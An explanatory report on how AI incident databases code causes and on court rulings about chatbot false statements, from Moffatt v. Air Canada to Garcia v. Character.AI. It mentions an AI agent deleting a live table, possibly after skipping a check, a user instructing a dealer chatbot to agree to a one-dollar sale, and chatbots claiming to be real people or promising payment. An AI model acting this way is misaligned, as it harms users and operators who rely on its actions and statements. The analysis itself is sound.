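*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four elements for an AI harm: an entity, a harm or potential harm that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The link is direct if the harm would not have occurred without the system's involvement or behaviour (but-for causation).

Two accidents illustrate the test. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not set its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI played no part in the crash, so this was not an AI harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its model had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised her late, so this was an AI harm.

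Two annotators code each incident in the database independently, and reviewers then check their work. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, the annotators record yes, no or maybe for whether the technology has a clear and direct link to the outcome. Another field records whether anyone intentionally developed or deployed the system to do the harm. For the shop, the answers would be yes to the first and no to the second. The engineer and the vendor could accept both answers, because their dispute is about something else.

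CSET's first taxonomy, which annotators applied to 100 incidents, covered causes in more detail. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives these definitions and counts. An incident could have more than one factor.

| Factor within the AI system | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The behaviour did not match what the designer or operator truly wanted | 45 |
| Robustness | The system became unsafe because of its surroundings or inputs | 35 |
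| Assurance | People could not adequately monitor or control the system | 16 |
| Unknown or unclear | | 22 |

"Specification" is close to misalignment but much broader. It would apply to the shop's agent whether the agent knowingly skipped a check or received a badly written instruction. The second taxonomy, which focuses on harm, has no such field.

### GMF's graded guesses about technical causes

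Analysts use GMF to try to infer an incident's technical cause from what is known about similar systems. Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate it on a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his Arabic post, "good morning", as "attack them".

The annotator first records the system's goal, translation, which is clear from the news reports. She then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, including one about gender bias in Google Translate. She uses these incidents and expert knowledge of translation software to record the likely methods, such as a neural network. Finally, she infers the technical failures, in this case distributional bias (skewed patterns in the data) and limited training data, a known problem for Arabic with its many dialects.

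Each label comes with the passage that supports it, the annotator's reasons and a grade. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines two grades, "known" for almost certain and "potential" for probable. A merely possible cause has no grade of its own. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of all labels were "potential". Annotators assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, compared with 1.20 goals, even though goals are much easier to establish. The method also risks circularity, since a wrong label on an early incident can influence later labels.

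In the shop's case, the annotator could record that the agent probably failed to tell a live table from a copy. She couldn't record the engineer's choice of password as a human mistake, because GMF covers only technical causes. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The harm from the deepfakes that circulated before Turkey's 2023 presidential election, for instance, did not depend on any technical failure.

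### MIT's entity, intent and timing

The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines the three variables in MIT's causal taxonomy. Entity records whether the main cause was AI, human or other. Intent records whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. Timing records whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

| Variable | Incidents by category |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
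| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | Post-deployment 958, pre-deployment 22, other 8 |

A coder must choose one entity, and the shop and the vendor disagree about which. Someone who has read only Monday's article would probably choose "AI", since the agent decided to delete the table. After Thursday's article, "human" seems at least as good a choice, because the definition includes improper use of AI systems.

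At least 127 of the 699 "AI" incidents must also be coded "intentional", because at most 281 of the 416 intentional incidents can have a human as the main cause and at most 8 can have "other". Many of the incidents coded both ways are probably scams or deepfakes, in which a person meant to do harm and the coder named the AI that produced the material. The 699 is therefore not a count of cases in which the model was at fault.

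Only 22 incidents are coded as pre-deployment, but design flaws may still be common. A flaw can enter during development and do no visible harm until customers use the product, and a coder who goes by the date of the harm will code that incident as "post-deployment".

### The OECD's vote among articles

The OECD runs a separate monitor that groups news articles into events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, each article about an event receives a label, and the most common label determines whether the event is classified as an incident or a hazard. If two of three articles are labeled as hazards, the event is classified as a hazard, even if the third article documents actual harm.

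A language model (OpenAI's o3-mini in the version described there) then writes the event's title and summary and fills in fields such as the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the country. These fields describe the damage, so a reader who wants the cause would have to look in the summary or the original articles.

### Six mechanisms of harm

In later work for CSET, Hoffmann studied how more than 200 incidents had unfolded, derived six mechanisms from them, and then tested the mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents from the database.

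| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that create fake nude images of real people |
| AI misuse (intentional) | A user does harm with the system against the developer's intentions | Forum users imitating celebrities' voices to spread hate |
| Attack on an AI system (intentional) | An attacker changes what the system does | Prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards |
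| AI failure (unintentional) | The system errs, malfunctions or gives biased output | A court risk score that wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often |
| Failure of human oversight (unintentional) | People fail to catch or overrule the system's errors | Reviewers of a voice-matching system that flagged 97% of English tests as suspicious |
| Integration harm (unintentional) | A working system does damage in the setting where someone deploys it | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff unpredictable hours |

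AI failure was the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. Another 48 involved either harm by design or misuse, but Hoffmann could not tell which because outsiders did not know whether the culprit had misused an ordinary model or used one built to cause harm. The counts for the six mechanisms add up to more than 200 because several can contribute to one incident.

Most incidents in the sample had unintentional mechanisms, which may be partly due to a coding rule. When a case lay on the border between harm by design and integration harm, Hoffmann assumed the harm was unintentional unless there was evidence against it. She describes intent as a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, but the two-way split has no separate category for either.

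The shop's deletion would count as an AI failure. It might also count as a failure of human oversight if somebody was supposed to be watching the agent.

### Where user error, misuse and misalignment would go

The definitions suggest the following placements.

| Scheme | User error | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET harm taxonomy, second version | No field | Only partly, through the question about intentional harm | No field |
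| GMF | Out of scope | Out of scope | No standard place, but annotators can add labels |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human, unintentional, post-deployment | Human, intentional, post-deployment | AI, with the intent unclear |
| MIT risk domains | "Overreliance and unsafe use" | "Malicious actors & misuse" | "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" |
| Hoffmann's mechanisms | Failure of human oversight, if the person was supervising | AI misuse, if malicious | Part of AI failure |
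| OECD monitor | No cause among the fields it names | No cause among the fields it names | No cause among the fields it names |

Misuse is the easiest of the three to classify, but only when somebody meant to do harm. Hoffmann's category excludes a mere breach of terms like the shop's, and such a breach would probably get the same code as user error under MIT's causal taxonomy. A vendor that calls the deletion "misuse" therefore uses the word more broadly than most of the databases do.

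User error is harder to classify. The engineer made her mistake when she set up the agent, before there was any output to supervise, so "failure of human oversight" fits poorly. MIT's "overreliance and unsafe use" fits better, although its definition mainly covers people who trust or depend on AI too much.

Only MIT's risk domains have a separate category for misalignment, and it is nearly empty. The domain for AI safety, failures and limitations contains 261 incidents, 253 of them in the subdomain for lack of capability or robustness. If the two levels of labels are consistent, misalignment and three other subdomains together contain at most eight incidents. Misalignment may have been rare among the incidents in the database, but the small number is weak evidence of how common it was, because news articles seldom include the transcripts and re-runs needed to tell a misaligned model from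 an incapable one, and without them "lack of capability" is the natural choice.

Misalignment raises another problem for the causal taxonomy, which treats an outcome as intentional if it was expected from pursuing a goal but doesn't specify whose goal. If the shop's agent skipped the check to finish sooner, the deletion might be intentional given the agent's goal but unintentional given everyone else's.

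### Remedies for uncertain causes

According to Paeth and colleagues, even compulsory reporting would leave gaps. Some information is lost for good, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the system had behaved differently.

Their main remedy is to record the uncertainty, as GMF does with its grades, supporting passages and written reasons. If the vendor later publishes the agent's logs, another annotator can see why the first chose "potential" and upgrade or remove the label. They also recommend refining definitions and examples over time. CSET did this, which reduced but didn't eliminate the differences between annotators.

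Some of those differences arise even when annotators agree on the facts. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Scottish football club whose automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Annotators could disagree about whether this harmed anyone. Pittaras and McGregor treat strong disagreement between annotators as a sign that a system is opaque and its failure hard to diagnose. That is reasonable for technical causes, but vague categories and different values also produce disagreement.

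### How often coders agree

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of the tracker, which uses a language model to label the AI Incident Database's reports. Two experts independently coded ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus label for each rating. The researchers compared eight language models' labels with that consensus.

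For ratings on an ordered scale, they used quadratic weighted kappa. This penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a rating of 1 against a 4 costs nine times as much as a 2 against a 3:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two experts scored 0.31 on the severity of harm, so their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. They agreed more on the risk level under the EU's AI Act, scoring 0.56. On that scale, four of the eight models scored below zero with the original instructions.

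The causal taxonomy was the easiest for the models. All eight matched the consensus on entity, intent and timing clearly more often than the experts had matched each other. This comparison flatters the models, because they were measured against the consensus while the experts were measured against each other. Suppose two experts agree on 60 of 100 ratings, and the consensus matches each of them on half of the other 40. Each expert then matches the consensus on 80 ratings. A model that matches it on 70 exceeds the human baseline of 60 but does worse than either expert.

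The researchers call the study a pilot and plan a larger one. With ten incidents, a single changed label moves some of the scores by ten percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on all five taxonomies after the researchers clarified the instructions about the AI Act, but they had refined the instructions on the same ten incidents. When the models coded an incident three times, the rate at which they gave the same answer ranged from 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6. Consistency is useful for tracking trends, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that always blamed the user would score 100%.

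The experts and the models could use only the reports in the database. High agreement would therefore show that they read the reports the same way, but the reports might still be wrong about the cause. For example, if Monday's article were the only one on file, everyone might agree on "AI" as the cause.

### What press coverage does to the labels

In March 2023, Hoffmann and Frase found that more than 99% of the database's reports came from English-language sources. Press coverage also favours some causes over others. A deepfake of a politician makes the news within hours. Chicago's police began using a gunfire detector in 2016, but the evaluation showing that the extra call-outs had slowed officers' response to emergency calls was not published until 2024. Hoffmann expects integration harms like this one to be underrepresented and malicious uses of generative AI to be overrepresented.

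The first article about an incident can shape its record long afterward. When sources are equally good, Atherton and McGregor prefer the earliest one that readers can open without paying. They recommend changing the description only if new information alters the essential event, the harm or the AI's role. The shop's record might therefore start from Monday's article, with the vendor's reply attached as a second report. An editor could reasonably decide either that the password changes the story or that it is a detail. Any label that a coder assigned on Monday stays until someone revisits it.

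Under the guide, an editor should revise a record if later reporting undermines a central claim, and may have to remove it if the evidence no longer supports any role for AI. This rule covers cases like the Swedish broadcaster's lost TV season, which was first blamed on an AI agent and later on people. Such clear reversals seem uncommon, at least for agents, since Wang and colleagues found only one other report that conflicted with its source. First reports probably mislead more often by leaving out a contributing cause, such as the password.

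These biases limit what anyone can conclude from the totals. Atherton and McGregor warn that a company may appear in many records because it sells many products, and that counts can't be treated as safety rates without knowing how much people use each system.

### Several taxonomies for one incident

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) allows several taxonomies side by side, though a new one should not largely duplicate those already in use. The database's editors do not try to settle on a single cause label. Paeth and colleagues likewise describe taxonomies as serving different purposes and audiences, in which case differences between them are to be expected. The shop's deletion can have a direct link to AI under CSET's test, a human main cause under MIT's and a data problem under GMF's, and all three can be correct.

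This answers only part of the objection. If two coders choose "AI" and "human" for the same field, either at least one has misapplied the definition or the definition is too vague to decide the case. Under the policy, definitions should be clear enough to resolve such disputes, and categories should not blame the parties. The second aim is difficult to meet when a field requires one main cause, since many readers will take the main cause to be the party at fault.

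A database could instead record the cause and the responsible party separately. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a taxonomy developed from 202 AI incidents, has separate categories for causes, responsible entities, and who disclosed the incident. With separate fields, an editor could enter the excessive permission as a cause of the shop's loss and leave open whether the engineer who granted it or the vendor whose product accepted it was responsible.

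## False statements by chatbots: when the company, the user or nobody is held responsible

A tribunal can decide who is responsible for a chatbot's false statement without learning why the chatbot produced it. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a ruling by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, Canada. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay, although the airline had given it no information about how the chatbot worked.

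### The chatbot's advice and the airline's own web page

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, which said that the airline did not accept requests after the trip.

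Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee said the bereavement fare was about C$380 per flight. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could claim it afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket out that day and a ticket back on 16 November, both at full price, and applied for the refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused to pay it. On 8 February 2023, a representative of the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that its reply had linked to the correct page.

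### The five elements of negligent misrepresentation

Negligent misrepresentation is a false or misleading statement, made without reasonable care, that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term, but tribunal member Christopher Rivers interpreted the claim that way. Moffatt had to show that each of its five elements was more likely true than not.

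| Element | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Air Canada owed one | Moffatt was its customer |
| Untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement | The chatbot's advice was wrong | A screenshot of the reply, the contradicting page and the airline's own admission |
| Negligence | Air Canada did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | It could not explain why customers should trust the page more, or check one part of the site against another |
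| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt relied on the advice, and reasonably | A customer had no reason to know which part of the site was right |
| Resulting loss | Moffatt paid too much | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, and had looked into the discount and pursued it |

The third finding is the weakest. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman regrets that the decision contains so little about why the airline was negligent. The tribunal's reasons on negligence mostly concern whether Moffatt should have read a second page. The tribunal did not identify anything Air Canada did carelessly, such as launching the chatbot without testing its answers about refunds. A company can take reasonable care and still publish an error, and Sookman thinks Air Canada might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot. Air Canada offered no such evidence,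 so the tribunal had little except the error on which to base its finding.

### The "separate legal entity"

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which is his wording, not the airline's. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. He reasoned that the chatbot, though interactive, was still part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

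On this view, the chatbot's reply was Air Canada's own statement, so there was no second party to blame. The tribunal did not have to consider whether software can be a legal agent. Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the reply, because companies are generally responsible for what their employees tell customers at work.

Sookman sees the ruling as a small extension of older law on automated tools. In 1972, a US court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had produced, and wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that if companies could escape liability by blaming faulty AI, they would have a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with it even where it made more mistakes.

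### The damages

The tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the same position as if the false statement had not been made. It subtracted what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate from the price Moffatt paid. Air Canada was best placed to prove that rate but supplied no figure, so Rivers inferred that the airline's evidence would not have helped its case and accepted the $380 figure from the phone call. He then added the taxes and airport charges that would have applied to a cheaper ticket.

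The decision contains two small slips in the arithmetic, which the table shows beside the tribunal's totals.

| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Correct total | Tribunal's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,640.36 | $1,630.36 |
| Price at the bereavement rate | $464.23 | $505.25 | $969.48 | $979.48 |
| Difference | $330.75 | $340.13 | $670.88 | $650.88 |

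The tribunal's total for the two tickets was $10 too low. It also put the first flight at the reduced rate at $474.23, although the items it listed ($380 fare, $62.12 charges and $22.11 tax) add up to $464.23. Both errors favoured the airline, so Moffatt received $20 too little. The order came to $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Air Canada wanted to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered, but had no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it.

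The award equals what Moffatt would have saved if the chatbot's advice had been true. The but-for test gives the same amount if Moffatt, given the correct rule, would have applied before flying. The tribunal did not explicitly say that Moffatt would have done this, but someone who asked about the discount on the day of the death would probably have filled in a form to get it.

### What the tribunal left open

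The tribunal did not find that the chatbot's answer was an AI hallucination, meaning false content that a language model makes up, though many accounts describe it as one. The chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Sookman later added a note that, according to an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, Air Canada's chatbot was not built with AI. If so, someone most likely wrote a wrong answer into a script, or did not correct the answer when the policy changed.

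The case is also little guide to how disclaimers would be treated. Air Canada referred to terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but did not produce them, so Rivers held that the airline had not proved a contractual defence. Nobody asked whether an outside supplier had built the chatbot and should share the cost.

Business Law Today notes that the Air Canada ruling came from a tribunal, not a court, and does not bind other tribunals or courts. The private-law scholar Steve Hedley (2024) told colleagues in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but he expected many similar disputes to follow.

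The incident databases are more definite about the cause than the tribunal was. A machine-made classification of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 639*, using the MIT taxonomies, codes it as "false or misleading information", with AI as the main cause, no intent, and timing after deployment. If a person wrote the wrong answer, "human" would be the better code, and the event might not even qualify for the database, since its editors must be able to identify an AI system. The record also lists the chatbot, alongside Air Canada, as an alleged developer and deployer, which is close to the idea that Rivers found remarkable. OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), a summary written by AI, goes further and states that the tribunal confirmed a direct link between the AI system's "malfunction" and the loss. The tribunal held that the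 airline was careless, and it made no finding of a malfunction.

The decision mentions a change by the airline only in citing the email of 8 February 2023, in which the representative wrote that Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The decision does not record whether the airline made the update. The order required only a payment.

### Walters v. OpenAI: a warning and a reader who did not believe

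On 3 May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a US gun-rights group. ChatGPT instead described a nonexistent suit in which the group's founder accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money, and produced the full text of a complaint. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Georgia law requires a defamation plaintiff to show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement to a third person and was at least negligent.

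His suit survived a motion to dismiss in January 2024, but in May 2025 the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the undisputed facts entitle one side to win. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the order at length. The order rests on several grounds, and any one of the first three would probably have been enough for OpenAI to win.

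- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI warned users repeatedly about errors, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things. According to the passage of the order that AEI reproduces, ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link he supplied and had no information from the period when the real complaint was filed. Within an hour and a half he knew that the accusation was false.
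- **Fault.** Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a product that OpenAI knew would make things up. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error however much care it took, which is strict liability and not negligence.
- **Damage.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.
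- **Actual malice.** The court treated Walters as a public figure, who must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to reduce errors industry-leading, and Walters did not call anyone to dispute this.

The main disagreement was over OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT's answers were unreliable. In the *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Walters's lawyers argued that the company was at fault because the warnings proved it knew it was spreading falsehoods. They also cited its chief executive's public statement that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone else did. They compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by saying that it may not be true.

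The comparison is somewhat persuasive. A warning protects the reader, who can decide to check, but it does little for the person the statement is about, who may never learn of it. Walters's difficulty was that the only reader had checked. If an employer had looked him up, believed the answer and cancelled a contract, he would have had both a loss and a misled reader, despite the same warnings. The court referred to a reader "in Riehl's position", which leaves room for a different result in such a case. Goldman remarks that lawsuits like this one will fail if general disclaimers are always enough, but he also thinks the case was too weak to teach much.

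The quality of the evidence matters when comparing Walters with Moffatt. In Moffatt, Air Canada said nothing about its precautions, and the tribunal found it careless. In Walters, only OpenAI presented an expert. Neither case included competing evidence about how the company tested its chatbot, so the rulings give little idea of how much testing is enough.

### German courts and the duty to double-check

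Two German rulings from May 2026 follow the reasoning in Moffatt more closely, although under different laws. In the first, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the beauty-treatment company Aesthetify over its website's chatbot. The chatbot had answered yes in April 2025 when asked whether the company's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The directors had never completed specialist training, and two other titles the chatbot gave them do not exist.

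Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its answers were not the company's conduct. An outside firm had built it, and the website texts that the company described as its only training material contained no such error. The company also argued that nobody could establish whether the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination had produced the answer. Causes can indeed be this hard to establish, but the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that this made no difference. The company had chosen to use the chatbot to communicate with customers and could control what it told them, so the answers were its own commercial conduct.

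The court treated Aesthetify's repair of the chatbot as evidence that the company controlled it. After receiving the association's warning letter, Aesthetify had switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally about specialists and a filter that suppressed the word. These changes worked, which showed that the company could have prevented the answers. Air Canada's promise to update its chatbot could have been used as similar evidence. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

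The second ruling concerns Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. The overviews had linked two publishing businesses to subscription traps and fraud, apparently by confusing them with other companies. A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), banned most of the contested statements. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and was liable only after notice of an obvious violation, which is the usual German rule for search engines. According to Vetrugno (2026) in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the court rejected this argument because an overview makes new claims that appear on none of the linked pages, and held that Google must answer for them as its own.

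The court also rejected the argument that users should verify the overview. According to Vetrugno, it noted that the text read like a complete answer and carried no visible warning. This is the clearest difference from Walters, where the warnings were repeated and the reader had heeded them. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are meant to reflect information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Google was set to appeal, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026).

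These rulings differ somewhat from Moffatt because German law lets a court order someone to stop making a false or misleading statement without proof of carelessness, and the association in the Aesthetify case did not have to show that a patient had believed the chatbot. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) nevertheless treats Hamm and Moffatt together as a sign that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. As of June 2026, it reported no known similar decision in the United States, where most lawsuits over harm to users' mental health rely on product liability instead.

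### Lawyers who filed invented cases

When a lawyer passes on a chatbot's false statement to a court, the court sanctions the lawyer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's suit against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts ten of them. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. He found bad faith because of "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court", according to the legal-data company Vaquill. The penalty was therefore for the lawyers' conduct as well as the false citations.

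Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a worldwide database of such decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025. According to Vaquill, it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Most involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

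The entries include warnings and orders to explain, and some concern AI use that nobody confirmed, so the figure is not a count of punished lawyers. Vaquill examined the 587 US entries that involve lawyers and found 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. In 466 of the 587, the database lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Courts usually don't need to know which tool was used, because under US rules the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it whatever software produced the error. Using a better tool does not excuse the lawyer either. In the case of one lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a product sold for legal research, the appeals court held that the risk of error remains even with tools from trusted providers.

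How a lawyer responds after the errors are found affects the penalty. A federal appeals court fined one lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern for the invented cases he cited was suspended for a year and a day, though the disciplinary judge stayed most of the suspension. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two, for $3,000. The third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway.

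Non-lawyers also have a duty to check, though the consequences for them are often milder. In April 2026 a self-represented party cited an invented case to the British Columbia tribunal that decided Moffatt. Charlotin records the outcome as "Argument ignored". The same month, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

Moffatt could trust a chatbot because the question was about a company's own refund policy, asked on that company's own website, and Moffatt had no professional duty to anyone. The lawyers in Mata could not, because they put their names to the output of a general-purpose chatbot and presented it to a judge. Looking up a case before citing it is an ordinary part of a lawyer's job.

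### A car for one dollar

In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, opened the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. Then he asked to buy a Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. The chatbot agreed, and Bakke posted the exchange online. The dealer did not sell him the car, and no court ruled on the offer.

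Bakke misused the chatbot in the broad sense, since he deliberately turned a customer-service tool against its purpose. The design was also flawed, because the dealer could have used a chatbot that couldn't quote prices or take new instructions from customers. A contract claim, though, would have depended mainly on whether a reasonable customer could think the dealer meant the offer. Bakke could not, because he had dictated its terms. A customer who asked an ordinary question and was quoted a price 10% too low would have a much better argument, even if the same lack of safeguards had caused the error.

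In January 2026 a Chinese court ruled that a chatbot's promise to pay a user was not a binding offer. The user, a man named Liang, had asked the chatbot about a university in June 2025, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated the claim, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. According to City News Service, the court reasoned that AI has no legal capacity and so cannot express a legally recognised intention. Chinese courts treat liability for the false information as a question of whether the provider was at fault, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Sixth Tone reports that neither side appealed.

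Rivers and the Hangzhou court both refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person, but they reached opposite results. Rivers attributed the chatbot's statement to Air Canada, which lost, while the Hangzhou court found that nobody had made the promise, and the company won. The facts partly explain the difference. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own policy to a customer who believed it, whereas Liang was asking about a university that the chatbot's company didn't run, and he had already challenged the answer when the chatbot produced the promise.

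### Who vouched for the statement, and who had to check it

Responsibility in these cases seems to depend on who presented the statement as reliable, whether it was reasonable to rely on it, and who had a duty to check it. The table below covers four hypothetical settings in which a language model produces the false refund rule from Moffatt. The last column is a guess based on the cases above, which come from several countries and involve different legal claims.

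| Setting | Who presents it as reliable | Reasonable to rely on it? | Who should check | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The airline's chatbot tells a customer | The airline | Yes | The airline | The airline, as in Moffatt |
| A general chatbot with clear warnings tells a traveller who doubts the answer | Nobody | No | The traveller | The traveller, if there is any loss |
| A travel agent copies it into paid advice | The agent | Yes, for the client | The agent | The agent, by analogy with Mata |
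| A customer instructs the airline's chatbot to promise a refund | Nobody | No | The customer, who already knows | The customer, as with the one-dollar car |

The hardest case lies between the first two rows. Many people believe general chatbots despite the warnings, and some lose money as a result. Walters does not settle their position because Riehl was sceptical, and the Munich ruling protects the businesses described in an overview rather than its readers. A developer would point to its warnings. The user could answer that the product is sold as a source of answers, and that a warning on every reply does not help anyone tell a good reply from a bad one.

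The cases in the first three rows could all have the same technical cause, and a coder using MIT's causal taxonomy could classify all three as "AI, unintentional, post-deployment".

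## Companion chatbots and minors: the design-defect claim against Character.AI

A companion chatbot plays a character and keeps up a relationship with its user, sometimes for months. When a family blames one for a child's death, the complaint is usually about the whole relationship rather than one false answer, so the rules on misrepresentation and defamation are of little use. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida argued instead that the company had designed its product badly and failed to warn of its dangers. The parties settled before trial, so the main legal result is the *Order* (2025) issued on 21 May by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in which Judge Anne Conway decided which claims could go ahead.

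### The allegations and the claims

According to the complaint, which was never tested at trial, Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. Users could talk to ready-made characters or create their own, and until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over. Sewell mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn. He left his basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters.

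A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and suspected social media. Sewell's parents took his phone away in February 2024. Five days later, on 28 February, he found the phone and wrote to the character, which kept to its role and asked him to come home to it. He died by suicide soon afterwards.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, in October 2024. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with Google and its parent company, Alphabet. She later agreed to drop Alphabet from the suit.

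| Claim | Garcia's main allegation | Outcome in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The app lacked age checks and other safeguards, and its characters imitated people | Continued, for defects in the app only |
| Failure to warn | She would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers | Continued |
| Negligence | The defendants released a product they knew to be risky | Continued |
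| Negligence per se (breach of a protective statute) | The sexual conversations broke a Florida law protecting children under 16 online | Continued |
| Deceptive trade practices | Characters insisted that they were real people, or posed as therapists | Continued |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendants profited from Sewell's fees and personal data | Continued |
| Aiding and abetting | Google knew of the danger and helped anyway | Continued |
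| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The defendants' conduct was outrageous | Dismissed |

Conway dismissed the last claim for good. In Florida, conduct usually has to include offensive physical contact to count as outrageous, and all of the conduct here took place online. It was also directed at Sewell, and his mother was not present.

The negligence claim also nearly failed. Florida law does not hold one person liable for another's suicide without a legal duty, which typically arises from custody, as when a hospital confines a patient. Garcia argued that the company's control over its app created such a duty, but she cited no authority and Conway did not accept the argument. Conway relied instead on a broader rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take precautions. The complaint alleged that the defendants had known the risks from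 the start.

### Two tests for a defective design

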